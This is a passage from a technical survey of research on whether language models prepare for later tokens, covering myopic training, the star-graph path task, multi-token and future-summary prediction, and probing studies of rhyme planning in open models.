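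The padding zeros allowed a more direct test. They are filler tokens, which add positions to the text but no information. The idea that a model might use such positions for hidden computation comes from *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman. Predicting that one zero follows another is trivial, so a model trained with all gradients has plenty of capacity at those positions to use for working out the answer. Myopic training does not reward a model for using that capacity to prepare for later tokens.

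Wu and colleagues therefore trained both kinds of model on factors of at most five digits, padded with zeros to either five digits or ten. Padding to ten digits puts at least five zeros after each factor. The zeros after the second factor are especially useful for computation, because by then the model has received the whole problem as input.

The ordinary model did better with the longer padding, solving 99 percent of problems with two five-digit factors and essentially all the smaller ones. The myopic model's accuracy fell from 39 to 5 percent with two five-digit factors, and from 98 to 43 percent with two four-digit factors. Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra zeros gave the myopic model nothing useful and made it harder for the model to attend to the relevant digits.

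This is good evidence that the ordinary model learned from later losses to compute something at the zeros. But it is less direct than the evidence from the sine task, because accuracy alone doesn't show what the model computed. The padding also changed the distance between the digits, which could affect the two models differently for reasons unrelated to pre-caching.

### Majority and Conditioned Majority

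Myopic training does not remove circuit sharing, so Rofin and colleagues trained models in all four combinations of ordinary or myopic training with tied or untied weights. Tied models used one set of weights throughout, while untied models did not share weights between the first ten positions and the later ones.

Both tasks use ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three. In Majority, the model has to name the most common token. In Conditioned Majority, it has to name the token that most often followed "A". The table gives the average accuracy on the first answer over ten random seeds.

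| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, tied | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary, untied | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Myopic, tied | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Myopic, untied | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Majority needs no preparation, while Conditioned Majority needs earlier positions to mark whether an "A" came just before them. Marking this about themselves would not help the answering positions, because the answer depends only on what followed "A" in the random part. Circuit sharing therefore cannot supply a useful mark, and the two myopic models got the same score whether or not they could share weights.

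A score of 0.76 is still well above guessing. Several tokens often tie for first place in such short sequences, so always naming the same token would be right roughly half the time if any tied token counts as correct. The myopic models probably learned a rough substitute, such as favouring tokens that were common overall.

The small drop to 0.96 in Majority may have a more mundane cause. If the gradient stops after the key and value matrices, as Rofin and colleagues describe, no later loss trains the first set of weights in the untied myopic model. Those weights learn only to predict random tokens, so they are not trained to produce keys and values that are easy to tell apart, even though the second set of weights relies on those keys and values.

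Rofin and colleagues also probed the first ten positions for two features: the most common token so far in Majority, and whether the previous token was "A" in Conditioned Majority. Neither feature helps predict the random tokens there. Both were hardest to read in the models that were myopic and untied, and restoring either the gradient from later positions or the shared weights made them easier to read.

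The influence measure splits a feature's growth during training among the three components of the gradient. In Majority, the feature came mostly from circuit sharing at the early positions. At the tenth position, where the model has to give its first answer and the feature becomes useful for the immediate prediction, it came mostly from the direct component. A model can therefore hold a running count of the most common token simply because it needs the count later and uses the same weights at every position.

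The results for Conditioned Majority were less clear. In the untied model, the mark came from the pre-cached component, as expected. In the tied model, no component clearly dominated, although the model got 99 percent of the first answers right. Rofin and colleagues suspect that shared gradients from the answering positions led the model to learn a less robust shortcut. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a model learned a particular circuit, even in a task built to require it.

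### A task where ordinary training fails to plan

In the examples so far, models learned to prepare correctly under ordinary training but not when stop-gradients blocked the training signal from later tokens. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a case where the model fails to learn even with that signal intact.

Their task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead out from a central node and never branch or meet. Suppose that node 7 is the centre, with one arm running 7 → 3 → 9 → 4 and another running 7 → 6 → 1 → 8. The prompt lists the edges in random order, followed by the start and the goal:

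`9→4, 7→6, 3→9, 1→8, 7→3, 6→1; start 7, goal 4`

The correct answer is "7, 3, 9, 4". The only decision is whether to go from 7 to 3 or to 6, and the easy way to decide is to work backwards from the goal, 4. Only one edge leads into 4, and it comes from 9. The edge into 9 comes from 3, and the edge into 3 comes from 7, so the first step must be 3.

Under teacher forcing, however, the model sees the correct path up to each token it has to predict:

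| Token to predict | Path it can already see | Simplest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | Trace the path back from 4 to 9 to 3 |
| 9 | 7, 3 | Find the edge that starts at 3 |
| 4 | 7, 3, 9 | Find the edge that starts at 9, or copy the goal |

After the first step, the model can follow one edge at a time without computing where the path leads. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

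The cheat is easy to learn, and once the model has learned it, the losses on 9 and 4 and their gradients are almost zero. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.999, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's score is only −0.001. Gradients can still flow through attention to earlier positions, but these losses now contribute very little.

This leaves the loss on the first step, where a model that guesses between two arms has a loss of 0.69 nats. Tracing the path backwards would lower that loss, but the loss gives the model little guidance in learning to do so, because a single wrong lookup in the chain makes the answer no better than a guess. Bachmann and Nagarajan formalise this by supposing that the model has to combine $l$ operations, each chosen from a set $\mathcal{C}$. If getting any one of them wrong scrambles the answer, a model that learns only from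 the first token has to search through about $|\mathcal{C}|^l$ combinations, or 100,000 for ten candidate operations and five steps. If the later tokens still provided a useful error, the model could learn the operations one at a time.

Planning in this task serves the immediate prediction, so the failure isn't a failure to pre-cache. It occurs without stop-gradients, and removing them wouldn't fix it. A later token can train earlier computation only if the model has no easier way to predict that token.

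Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs with nodes numbered from 0 to 99. Within each experiment, the training and test graphs all had the same shape. The models were a small transformer trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent architecture without attention. All of them could fit the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs they found the right path about as often as if they had picked an arm at random, which is half the time with two arms and a fifth with five. Training some of the models for as many as 500 epochs (passes through the data) didn't help.

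Further tests showed that the error occurred at the first step. When the researchers scored only the first node after the start, accuracy was again about one in $d$, where $d$ is the number of arms. They then supplied a randomly chosen first node and let the model continue. In nearly all settings, it followed that arm to the end almost every time, whether or not the arm led to the goal, as expected if it had learned the cheat.

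Two changes to training removed the problem, at least partly. When the model had to write the path in reverse, from the goal back to the start, even small models trained from scratch learned the task, because each step, including the first, was then a single lookup. The other change, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call teacherless training, replaced the visible path with copies of one meaningless token, so the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt alone. On most graphs the model could not fit even the training data, but on some of the easier ones it learned the task and solved new graphs too. It learned the later nodes first, which suggests that it was working backwards from the goal.

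Later work has weakened the claim that teacher forcing makes the task unlearnable. Frydenlund's *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) showed that models can learn it with teacher forcing in alternative settings, and noted that the teacherless method did not work consistently. Frydenlund's follow-up, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), still attributes the original failure to excess supervision, but presents several ways for ordinary left-to-right transformers to solve the task. On this account, the task is hard because it is so minimal that a model can't learn it in parts.

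Nagarajan makes a similar point in an FAQ about the original paper. He expects models to solve the task if the training data mixes graphs of different sizes. A model would then learn the first lookup from short arms and the next from slightly longer ones. In the idealised search above, a model that could learn the five operations one at a time would try at most 50 candidates instead of 100,000 combinations.

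He also agrees that the complete failure depends on arms that don't branch, which is unlike language. After "So long and thanks", many continuations are possible, so a simple lookup can't reduce the loss on later words to zero, and there is usually some error left that preparation could reduce. The star graph proves that next-token training can fail to learn a simple plan that the model is able to represent, but it doesn't show how often this happens in text.

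He asks whether next-token training on demonstrations of a new skill would teach that skill, so it matters little to his argument that existing language models can solve such puzzles when asked. Even when a model eventually learns the skill, he suggests, training may waste data and computation on the gradients that teach the cheat.

### Adding a loss for later tokens

If later tokens become too easy once the model can see the ones before them, training can ask for them earlier. In multi-token prediction, extra output heads (small additional networks on top of the transformer) predict tokens further ahead from the same position. With $\tau$ predictions per position, the loss is

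$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}} = -\sum_{t} \sum_{k=1}^{\tau} \ln p(x_{t+k} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t).$$

At node 7 in the example, the model now has to predict 9 as well as 3, without having seen 3. Following one edge at a time no longer works, because it doesn't show whether the second node is 9 or 1. The model can therefore reduce its loss on 9 by using information about which arm is correct.

Unlike the off-diagonal gradient, this signal enters at the top of the column for node 7 and trains the hidden states there directly, whether or not any later position attends to them. Stop-gradients in attention would not block it, so a model trained with them could still learn to represent later tokens.

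Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues tested the method on star graphs with two arms in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (ICLR 2026). They also proposed an alternative, future summary prediction, in which a single extra head predicts a summary of many later tokens. The simplest summary is a bag of words, which lists the tokens that occur in a window of future text and ignores their order. At node 7, the head has to predict that 9 and 4 are coming and that 1 and 8 are not.

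| Training | Shorter arms, $G(2,6)$ | Longer arms, $G(2,8)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| One extra token | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Two extra tokens | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Three extra tokens | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Four extra tokens | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Bag-of-words summary | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The numbers are average accuracies for the whole path, and guessing an arm would give 0.5. Predicting a few extra tokens was enough for the shorter arms, but even four made no difference for the longer ones. The bag-of-words summary solved the task for both lengths.

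The distance to the goal may explain much of this. The node just before the goal is the easiest to work out from the prompt because it takes only one lookup. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's notation, each arm of a $G(2,6)$ graph has five nodes after the start, so three extra heads are enough to predict the node before the goal from the start. Each arm of a $G(2,8)$ graph has seven, and four extra heads stop one node short of it. The summary includes that node for both graphs, and from there the model can learn the rest of the path backwards. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because one or two extra heads also helped on the shorter graph.

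Predicting a bag of words helps less when most of the tokens to come are unpredictable, as Mahajan and colleagues showed with another constructed task. Each sequence contained several unrelated groups of tokens, so no group helped to predict the others, but the bag-of-words head still had to predict all the later tokens. The head sped up learning only when there were few groups, and the benefit disappeared with more than six.

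Their solution was to learn the summary. They trained a second language model to read text from right to left and used its hidden state, computed from the tokens after the next one, as the target for the extra head. The reverse model uses those tokens to predict the one before them, so its hidden state should keep what is relevant to that token and drop much of the rest. With this target, models learned the grouped task faster than with next-token prediction for every number of groups tested, though all the methods eventually solved it.

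Mahajan and colleagues then trained models with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. The extra-token model had only one additional head, to match the summary method. The table gives results in percent on school science questions (ARC), mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH) and programming tasks (MBPP and HumanEval+). For mathematics and programming, a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

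| Benchmark | Next token only | One extra token | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 73.6 | 76.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.1 | 55.2 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.5 |
| MATH | 34.2 | 30.9 | 35.1 |
| MBPP | 65.7 | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 47.8 | 54.1 | 54.1 |

The learned summary did better than next-token training on every benchmark except GSM8K, though on MATH the difference was smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Predicting one extra token helped with science questions and programming but hurt mathematics. These gains are far smaller than those on the star graph, where the right extra loss raised accuracy from chance to 100 percent. We would expect this if next-token training on ordinary text already rewards looking ahead in many ways.

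The results depended heavily on what the extra head was trained to predict. Training it to predict one token picked at random from the next 32 lowered the ARC-Easy score to 56.4, well below next-token training. Predicting a bag of words over the next 100 tokens raised GSM8K to 71.4 but lowered ARC-Easy to 66.2. In the smaller models, with 3 billion weights, the learned summary raised GSM8K from 41.0 to 43.6 but scored slightly lower than next-token training on ARC-Challenge.

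The comparison also gave every method the same data but not the same amount of computation. The reverse model is as large as the main one and trains for as many steps, so the learned summary roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Mahajan and colleagues consider this reasonable when data is scarcer than computing power. They did not test how much of the improvement a next-token model could have achieved with twice the computation.

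## What cutting the signal costs on ordinary text

On ordinary text, models trained myopically predict worse than models trained with all gradients, with published gaps ranging from 0.12 to 0.76 nats per token. The 0.76 gap comes from the smaller model, even though two other sets of experiments found that the gap grows with model size.

| Model | Text | Starting weights | Ordinary loss | Myopic loss | Gap |
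|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | MS MARCO, 64 tokens | Random | 3.28 | 3.40 | 0.12 |
| Pythia, 14 million to 2.8 billion | The Pile, 64 tokens | Pretrained | Plotted only | Plotted only | Grows from 70 million up |
| Conjecture's models, 117 million to 1.5 billion | Not stated | Not stated | Unpublished | Unpublished | Minimal at first, then grows |
| Four-layer model | TinyStories, 64 tokens | Random | 2.53 | 3.29 | 0.76 |

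### GPT-2

Wu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 on 4.6 million sequences from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset of search questions and web passages. They cut every sequence to 64 tokens and made one pass through the data, which took about 9,000 steps. They also trained the two comparison models, the local myopic model and the "transformer bigram".

| Training | Loss | Difference from ordinary |
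|---|---|---|
| Local myopic | 3.26 | −0.02 |
| Ordinary | 3.28 | |
| Myopic | 3.40 | +0.12 |
| "Transformer bigram" | 5.33 | +2.05 |

A gap of 0.12 nats means the myopic GPT-2 gave the correct token about 11 percent less probability, as a geometric mean over tokens. In Monea and colleagues' experiments, ordinary transformers with 131 million weights had a loss 0.25 nats lower than those with 53 million. The myopic model's gap is about half that, though the comparison is rough because the two teams used different text and sequence lengths.

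Removing all context, as the bigram model does, raises the loss by 2.05 nats, so the myopic model kept about 94 percent of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues take this as support for the breadcrumbs hypothesis, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadcrumbs. The bigram model lacks both the earlier words and anything computed from them. The myopic model can read those words directly in its first layer, without any breadcrumbs, and some of its 1.93-nat advantage over the bigram model must come from that. A better baseline would let every layer read the embeddings of earlier tokens but nothing computed from context. Without that baseline, the experiment shows that blocking the training signal from later predictions raises GPT-2's loss only slightly, but not how much the model relies on breadcrumbs.

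The local myopia bonus of 0.02 nats suggests that the ordinary model gave up very little accuracy on present predictions to prepare for later ones. Together with the gap of 0.12, it suggests that preparation improved later predictions and mostly used spare capacity. This looks more like the toy case with two separate numbers than the one with a shared number.

The bonus is a rough estimate, however, because Wu and colleagues give no error bars for it and the comparison with the ordinary model isn't quite even. The local myopic model could use a finished model's keys and values from the start of its own training, but the ordinary model had to learn to predict while the keys and values at its earlier positions were still changing. This advantage may account for some of the 0.02.

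All of these models also had little training for their size, about 294 million tokens, or 2.4 per weight. A common rule of thumb is about 20. More training might have narrowed the gap, if myopic models just learn more slowly, or widened it, if ordinary models learn their pre-caching circuits late.

*Distillation of ‘Do language models plan for future tokens’* reports the researchers' reply when asked whether longer training would close the gaps. They said they had used a single pass over a large dataset to avoid effects such as overfitting. They added that the myopic model's loss in the sine task had stayed flat for the whole run, so more training seemed unlikely to help. That is a reasonable answer for the sine task, but it doesn't settle whether longer training would close the gap on text, where the myopic model did learn.

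### Loss by position

Wu and colleagues also compared the two GPT-2 models position by position. To reduce noise, they slid a window over a 100,000-token sample from PG-19, a collection of books. The overall loss was 4.67 for the ordinary model and 4.77 for the myopic one. The gap of 0.10 is similar to the one on MS MARCO, though both losses are much higher, presumably because neither model had trained on books.

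The myopic model had the lower loss at the beginning of the window but quickly fell behind as the number of earlier tokens grew. According to Wu and colleagues, it starts ahead because it can use all its computation for the next token, and falls behind because its earlier positions have prepared nothing for later ones.

Position 1 has no earlier positions to read, so a lack of preparation can't hurt it, and only the bonus can appear there. At later positions, the malus appears as well and soon outweighs the bonus. The early lead is therefore some evidence that ordinary training trades present accuracy for later accuracy, though the small local bonus suggests that it doesn't trade much.

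Weight sharing is another possible explanation. During training, the myopic model gets less useful information from earlier positions, so its weights may become specialised in predicting from little information, as the first positions require. The ordinary model's weights would come to rely on information prepared at earlier positions, which the first positions lack. In that case, the myopic model could have lower loss at the first positions even if the ordinary model used no capacity there for later tokens. We can't tell the two explanations apart from the curve of loss by position.

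The curve also implies that the average gap depends on sequence length. If the myopic model keeps falling further behind as the preceding text grows, the gap between the same two training methods would be larger on longer texts. In a comment that the *Distillation* quotes, the researchers suggested that the lack of pre-caching "may compound" along the sequence.

In longer texts, information from further back helps prediction. Monea and colleagues trained with a context of 4,096 tokens, and the loss rose when they restricted two of their architectures to the 64 most recent stored states. They also measured the gradient that a position receives from losses up to 512 tokens ahead. Experiments on 64-token sequences leave out all such long-range effects. But the information from further back could consist largely of breadcrumbs, so the myopia gap on longer texts wouldn't necessarily be large.

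### Larger models

Wu and colleagues tested whether the gap was small only because GPT-2 is small, using Pythia, a family of language models that share a design and differ in size. They further trained each of eight models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, once with all gradients and once with myopic training. Each run used 10 million sequences of 64 tokens from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text.

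The gap in loss grew with model size among models with at least 70 million weights. The *Distillation* describes a similar pattern in the benchmark results, which Wu and colleagues plotted but did not tabulate. They concluded that pre-caching is no longer negligible in a model with 2.8 billion weights.

Unlike the GPT-2 models, the Pythia models had already been trained normally, because 10 million short sequences are too few to train the larger ones from scratch. Since stop-gradients don't affect the forward pass, the two copies of each model started with the same loss. The gap therefore measures how much their losses diverged during the additional training, and it could be larger or smaller than the gap between models trained from scratch.

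The gap could be larger because the pretrained model contains circuits that depend on pre-caching. Myopic training no longer maintains the earlier part of such a circuit, so that part may deteriorate before later positions learn to work without it. A model trained myopically from the start would never have depended on it. Some of the gap would then come from switching to a new training rule.

It could also be less, because myopic training doesn't necessarily remove existing preparation. In the toy case with two separate numbers, suppose $b$ starts at 3, where ordinary training left it. The present loss doesn't depend on $b$, so myopic training leaves it at 3 and the gap is 0. The gap was 9 when $b$ started at 0. The myopic Pythia models may likewise have kept useful features that they could not have learned myopically.

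Either effect could vary with size and distort the trend. The additional training used 640 million tokens, about 46 per weight for the smallest model but 0.23 for the largest. The largest model also had a lower learning rate than the smallest, and it took eight times as many steps because the larger models used smaller batches.

These settings can't explain the whole trend, because they were identical within two pairs of models (70 and 160 million weights, and 1 and 1.4 billion), and the larger model in each pair still had the larger gap. But the amount of text per weight differed within each pair, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of size.

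Earlier informal experiments at Conjecture, an AI safety company, point in the same direction. The researchers trained four ordinary and four myopic transformers, with 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, on the same data. They tuned the training settings separately for each architecture, so the myopic models didn't have to use settings chosen for ordinary training. In these experiments, myopic training reduced performance very little at 117 million weights and more as the models grew. The researchers published no figures, described the experiments as preliminary and told readers not to treat them as strong evidence.

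In both sets of experiments, the performance gap caused by stop-gradients grows with model size, and the result for Conjecture's smallest model is consistent with the small gap that Wu and colleagues measured for GPT-2. Together, they make the trend more believable than either would alone. An online commenter guessed that with stop-gradients, the computation used to train GPT-4 might produce only a model at the level of GPT-3. The evidence supports the direction of that guess, but the published numbers don't let us estimate the gap for models that large.

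The gap may grow with model size just because larger models have more layers and more spare capacity to prepare for later tokens. It needn't mean that present and later predictions compete more strongly in larger models, since the gap can be large without any competition, as in the toy case with two separate numbers.

Results from Monea and colleagues seem to fit this reading, although they did no myopic training. The advantage of their two-stream architecture over an ordinary transformer grew with model size. They see this as a sign that separating the two roles matters more at larger scale. But they also trained a control model that inserts the same number of extra tokens without separating the roles:

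| Weights | Gain over ordinary transformer | Gain over control with extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 0.042 | 0.021 |
| 131 million | 0.048 | 0.019 |
| 379 million | 0.058 | 0.020 |
| 831 million | 0.067 | 0.021 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.068 | 0.020 |

The gain over the control hardly changes, so almost all the growth with size comes from something the control model shares, most likely the extra computation. If the gain over the control measures the competition between the two roles, that competition was small and roughly constant over a thirtyfold range of sizes. These figures come from one training run per model, though Monea and colleagues confirmed with three seeds at 131 million weights that the separated architecture was significantly better than the control.

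As of October 2026, no published myopic training run on text appears to use a model with more than 2.8 billion weights or to report losses for sequences longer than 64 tokens. Recent work on a different kind of cut shows that blocking gradients doesn't always do more harm at larger scales. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes models of up to 400 million weights whose layers are split into blocks, each with its own loss. Gradients don't pass between blocks, but the scheme doesn't target the gradient between positions. Going from two blocks to four more than doubled the gap to ordinary training, but with four blocks the gap shrank as the models grew.

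### A much larger gap on children's stories

Rofin and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 128-dimensional hidden states and, excluding embeddings, about a hundredth as many weights as GPT-2. They used 64-token excerpts from TinyStories, a collection of children's stories that GPT-4 wrote in simple language. Across ten random seeds, the average loss was 2.53 for the ordinary models (reported spread 0.10) and 3.29 for the myopic ones (reported spread 0.02).

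The gap of 0.76 nats means that the myopic models gave the correct token less than half the probability that the ordinary models did. It is larger than the difference of 0.65 nats between the smallest and largest ordinary transformers of Monea and colleagues, although that comparison again involves different text. Rofin and colleagues conclude that coherent text generation requires pre-caching. The gap is too large to come from the random seeds, but it is a difference in prediction loss, and they did not compare the coherence of stories that the two kinds of model generated.

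If the trend in Pythia and in Conjecture's models extended down to this size, the gap would be smaller than GPT-2's. It is six times as large, so something other than size must account for the difference. Rofin and colleagues discuss how their work relates to that of Wu and colleagues but don't test why the two gaps differ. The explanations below are all untested.

The most likely explanation is where the gradient stops. Rofin and colleagues describe a cut after the key and value matrices, so, unlike in the GPT-2 experiment, losses at later positions don't train these matrices to keep useful information. Each of the small model's four heads compresses a hidden state of 128 numbers into a key and a value of 32 numbers each. Much of the information useful at later positions may therefore be lost, even if the earlier hidden state contains it.

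This handicap did not visibly harm the myopic model with shared weights in the Majority task, but that task has only three tokens to tell apart, while a model of English has thousands.

The small models' short training may also matter. They trained for 1,000 steps, going through 256,000 excerpts four times, while GPT-2 trained for about 9,000 steps. In the toy case where both losses had the same target, blocking the later signal slowed learning without changing the final result. If the same happens on text, a gap measured early will be larger than the final one. The myopic models' loss was higher from very early in training, which is equally consistent with this explanation and with the later cut.

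When Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer model on Othello moves for 5,000 steps, myopic training was much less stable than ordinary training and did not reach the same performance. They used only one seed, but the result suggests that myopic models may perform worse partly because they are harder to optimise.

Depth could also contribute. A later position can make up for missing preparation by doing the work in its own layers, and the small model has only four layers, compared with GPT-2's twelve. But a deeper model can also learn more elaborate preparation, which would make its gap larger. The Pythia results suggest that this second effect is stronger, at least for models with 70 million weights or more, though the balance might be different in a model with only four layers.

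The text itself is another possible explanation. Children's stories often repeat names and objects, so a model can predict well by finding an earlier mention of a word and copying what followed it. This takes a circuit with two attention steps, called an induction head, and myopic training may produce it late or not at all. The larger spread among the ordinary models could be because the circuit formed sooner with some seeds than with others.

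The two gaps are also hard to compare because there is no bigram baseline for TinyStories. GPT-2's gap was about 6 percent of the total benefit of context, but we don't know whether the small model's gap of 0.76 nats is a modest share of that benefit or nearly all of it.

Training the small model on TinyStories with each of the two cuts, for much longer than 1,000 steps, would distinguish between the first two explanations. This would take little compute, since each original run processed only about 65 million tokens. Until someone does this, the GPT-2 result is the better estimate of how much pre-caching helps on short texts, because its myopic model could still learn how to read earlier positions.

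## Which features of trained models come from later tokens

The myopia gap doesn't show which features a model learns because of later tokens. Several teams have searched ordinarily trained models for information about later tokens. Rofin and colleagues went further and traced individual features to the part of the training signal that produced them.

### Later tokens in earlier hidden states

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used the hidden state at a single position of GPT-J-6B, a language model with 6 billion weights, to estimate what the model would predict beyond the next token. At some layers, the estimates matched the model's own later predictions more than 48 percent of the time.

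Hidden states can also represent facts before the model has to output them. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", although the next word is "is", and removing that representation could stop it from naming Austin afterwards. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues traced this kind of recall to hidden states at the subject's name. They used activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with the corresponding one from another run and measures how the output changes.

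In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku prepares for a rhyme a whole line ahead. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Its hidden states at the line break already contained features for "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed these features, the model ended the line on other words, such as "habit", much more often. The middle of the line changed as well, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". Injecting "green", which doesn't rhyme, could produce a line that ended in "green".

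Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object in *What's the plan?* that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders can't check. Three teams have since run similar tests on models with public weights.

### Planning in open models

Both Maar et al. and Hanna and Ameisen divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, a representation at an earlier position causes the model to produce a particular word later. In backward planning, the same representation also changes the words in between so that they lead up to the planned word.

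The choice between "a" and "an" is a minimal case of preparing for later tokens because it depends only on the next word. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an accountant". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always predicted "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right.

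To find out how, they used transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that approximate each feed-forward layer using a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is". When the correct article was "an", setting such features to zero lowered its probability in cases the model had got right, and multiplying them by five raised it in cases the model had got wrong. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", which the models tend to predict anyway.

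Couplets require look-ahead over more words. Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen-3 models do most of the computation for the rhyme near the end of the second line. There, features that detect the approaching line end make the model attend back to the end of the first line and fetch the rhyme sound. When the researchers swapped the rhyme features at the end of the first line for those of another rhyme, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. This is forward planning, but there was little sign of backward planning, in which the model chooses earlier words to lead up to the rhyme. With the swap in place, the model was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original version of the second line as after the altered one.

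Maar and colleagues found backward planning in couplets in all 23 models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion weights. To switch the rhyme, they computed the average difference between the hidden states for lines with two different rhymes, multiplied it by 1.5 and added it at a single position. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. To test the words in between, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word. After "And stood for years, enduring every", for example, it should tend to supply "trick" if the line was written to rhyme with "brick". In every model, words with the planned rhyme came up more often than chance.

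The two results may differ because the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the swapped rhyme in place while the model chose the last word, which could hide a small contribution from the earlier words of the second line. Maar and colleagues removed both, so only the second line could favour the rhyme. Their test has a different weakness, because lines that end in "night" or "light" tend to share subjects as well as sounds, and the added vector may carry some of that subject matter. The model might then write about darkness and end on "night" without having planned a rhyme.

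Maar and colleagues got their most consistent results by changing the hidden state at the last word of the first line. In early layers, this is close to changing the word itself, so a model that only looked for a rhyme at the end of the second line would respond the same way. The line break is a better place to test for a plan because its token has no rhyme of its own.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions in 14 models. They replaced the hidden states at one position with those from a prompt whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright". They then counted how often the second line rhymed with the word from that prompt. The table gives results for four of the models, with the states replaced in all layers.

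| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the line break much. When Ma and Rui replaced one layer at a time, the effect at the last word dropped around layer 30, while the effect at the line break rose to a peak of 63 percent at layer 33. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the information from the last word to the line break. Passing the other rhyme through those heads alone changed the rhyme in 57 percent of samples. With only five pairs of prompts, these rates are rough (the 95 percent interval for the peak runs from 48 to 78), but the contrast with the other models is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts.

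Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma 3 27B, and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. The effect appeared in the versions without instruction tuning too, so it doesn't require later training stages.

With linear probes, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme word at the line break in the largest model of every family, including the two whose output barely changed when they replaced the hidden state there. Hanna and Ameisen found a similar mismatch when they asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four animals would appear, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances misses and false alarms) of 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3 8B in almost every layer. Yet when they replaced all the hidden states at that token with those from another prompt, the animal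 usually didn't change, and the other prompt's animal appeared less than 10 percent of the time.

How far ahead a probe can predict depends on the text. On varied ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes got worse with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, the probes could still predict the rhyme word, which came about eight tokens after the line break on average. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar contrast on artificial data. In models trained on strings from a formal grammar, the computation before the first output was informative mainly about the next few tokens, while in models trained to find paths it was also informative about much later tokens.

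### Other explanations of look-ahead

Pre-caching is one possible source of such look-ahead, but the same information could have arisen without any gradient from later losses.

A feature that represents a planned word may help predict the next token. Expecting "accountant" helps the model choose "an", so the loss on "an" can train the feature directly. This makes planning harder to use as evidence of pre-caching, because the more clearly a planned word affects the very next token, the less we need a later loss to explain why the model represents it.

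Look-ahead may also consist of breadcrumbs, features that help predict the next token and also carry information about later ones. A model that recognises the phrase at "So long and thanks" can predict "for" more confidently, and a probe could probably predict "all" from the same hidden state. Fixed phrases, names and repeated passages work this way, and they are common enough to account for much of what Pal and colleagues measured. Hanna and Ameisen give the extreme case of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the later numbers, even though the task requires no planning.

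Circuit sharing may explain why models represent the rhyme sound at the line break. A model needs that sound just before the last word of the second line. The weights that fetch it there may also fetch it at the line break, even if it doesn't help predict the first word of the new line.

This would explain the results for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. If replacing the hidden state at the line break hardly affects the rhyme, then the loss on the rhyme word hardly depends on that state, and its gradient does little to keep the information there. Gemma-3-27B is a better candidate for pre-caching. Its later words do depend on the hidden state at the line break, so errors in the rhyme send a gradient back to that position. But that gradient might only have strengthened something the model would have learned anyway, and the couplet studies can't rule this out because they all examined finished models.

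### Tracing a feature through training

Rofin and colleagues follow a feature while the model learns it. They first train a model in the ordinary way and save the final weights $\theta^*$. Then they fit linear probes to the trained model's hidden states, one for each feature, layer and position. Each probe gives a direction $w$ along which the hidden state varies with the feature. Finally, they train the model again with the same starting weights, random seed and data order, so that it goes through exactly the same steps. They need the second run because the directions are unknown until the first ends, and storing every gradient from the first run would take too much disk space.

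At each step of the second run, they measure how far the feature still is from its final form. With $h_\theta$ for the hidden state at the chosen position and layer under weights $\theta$, the mismatch is

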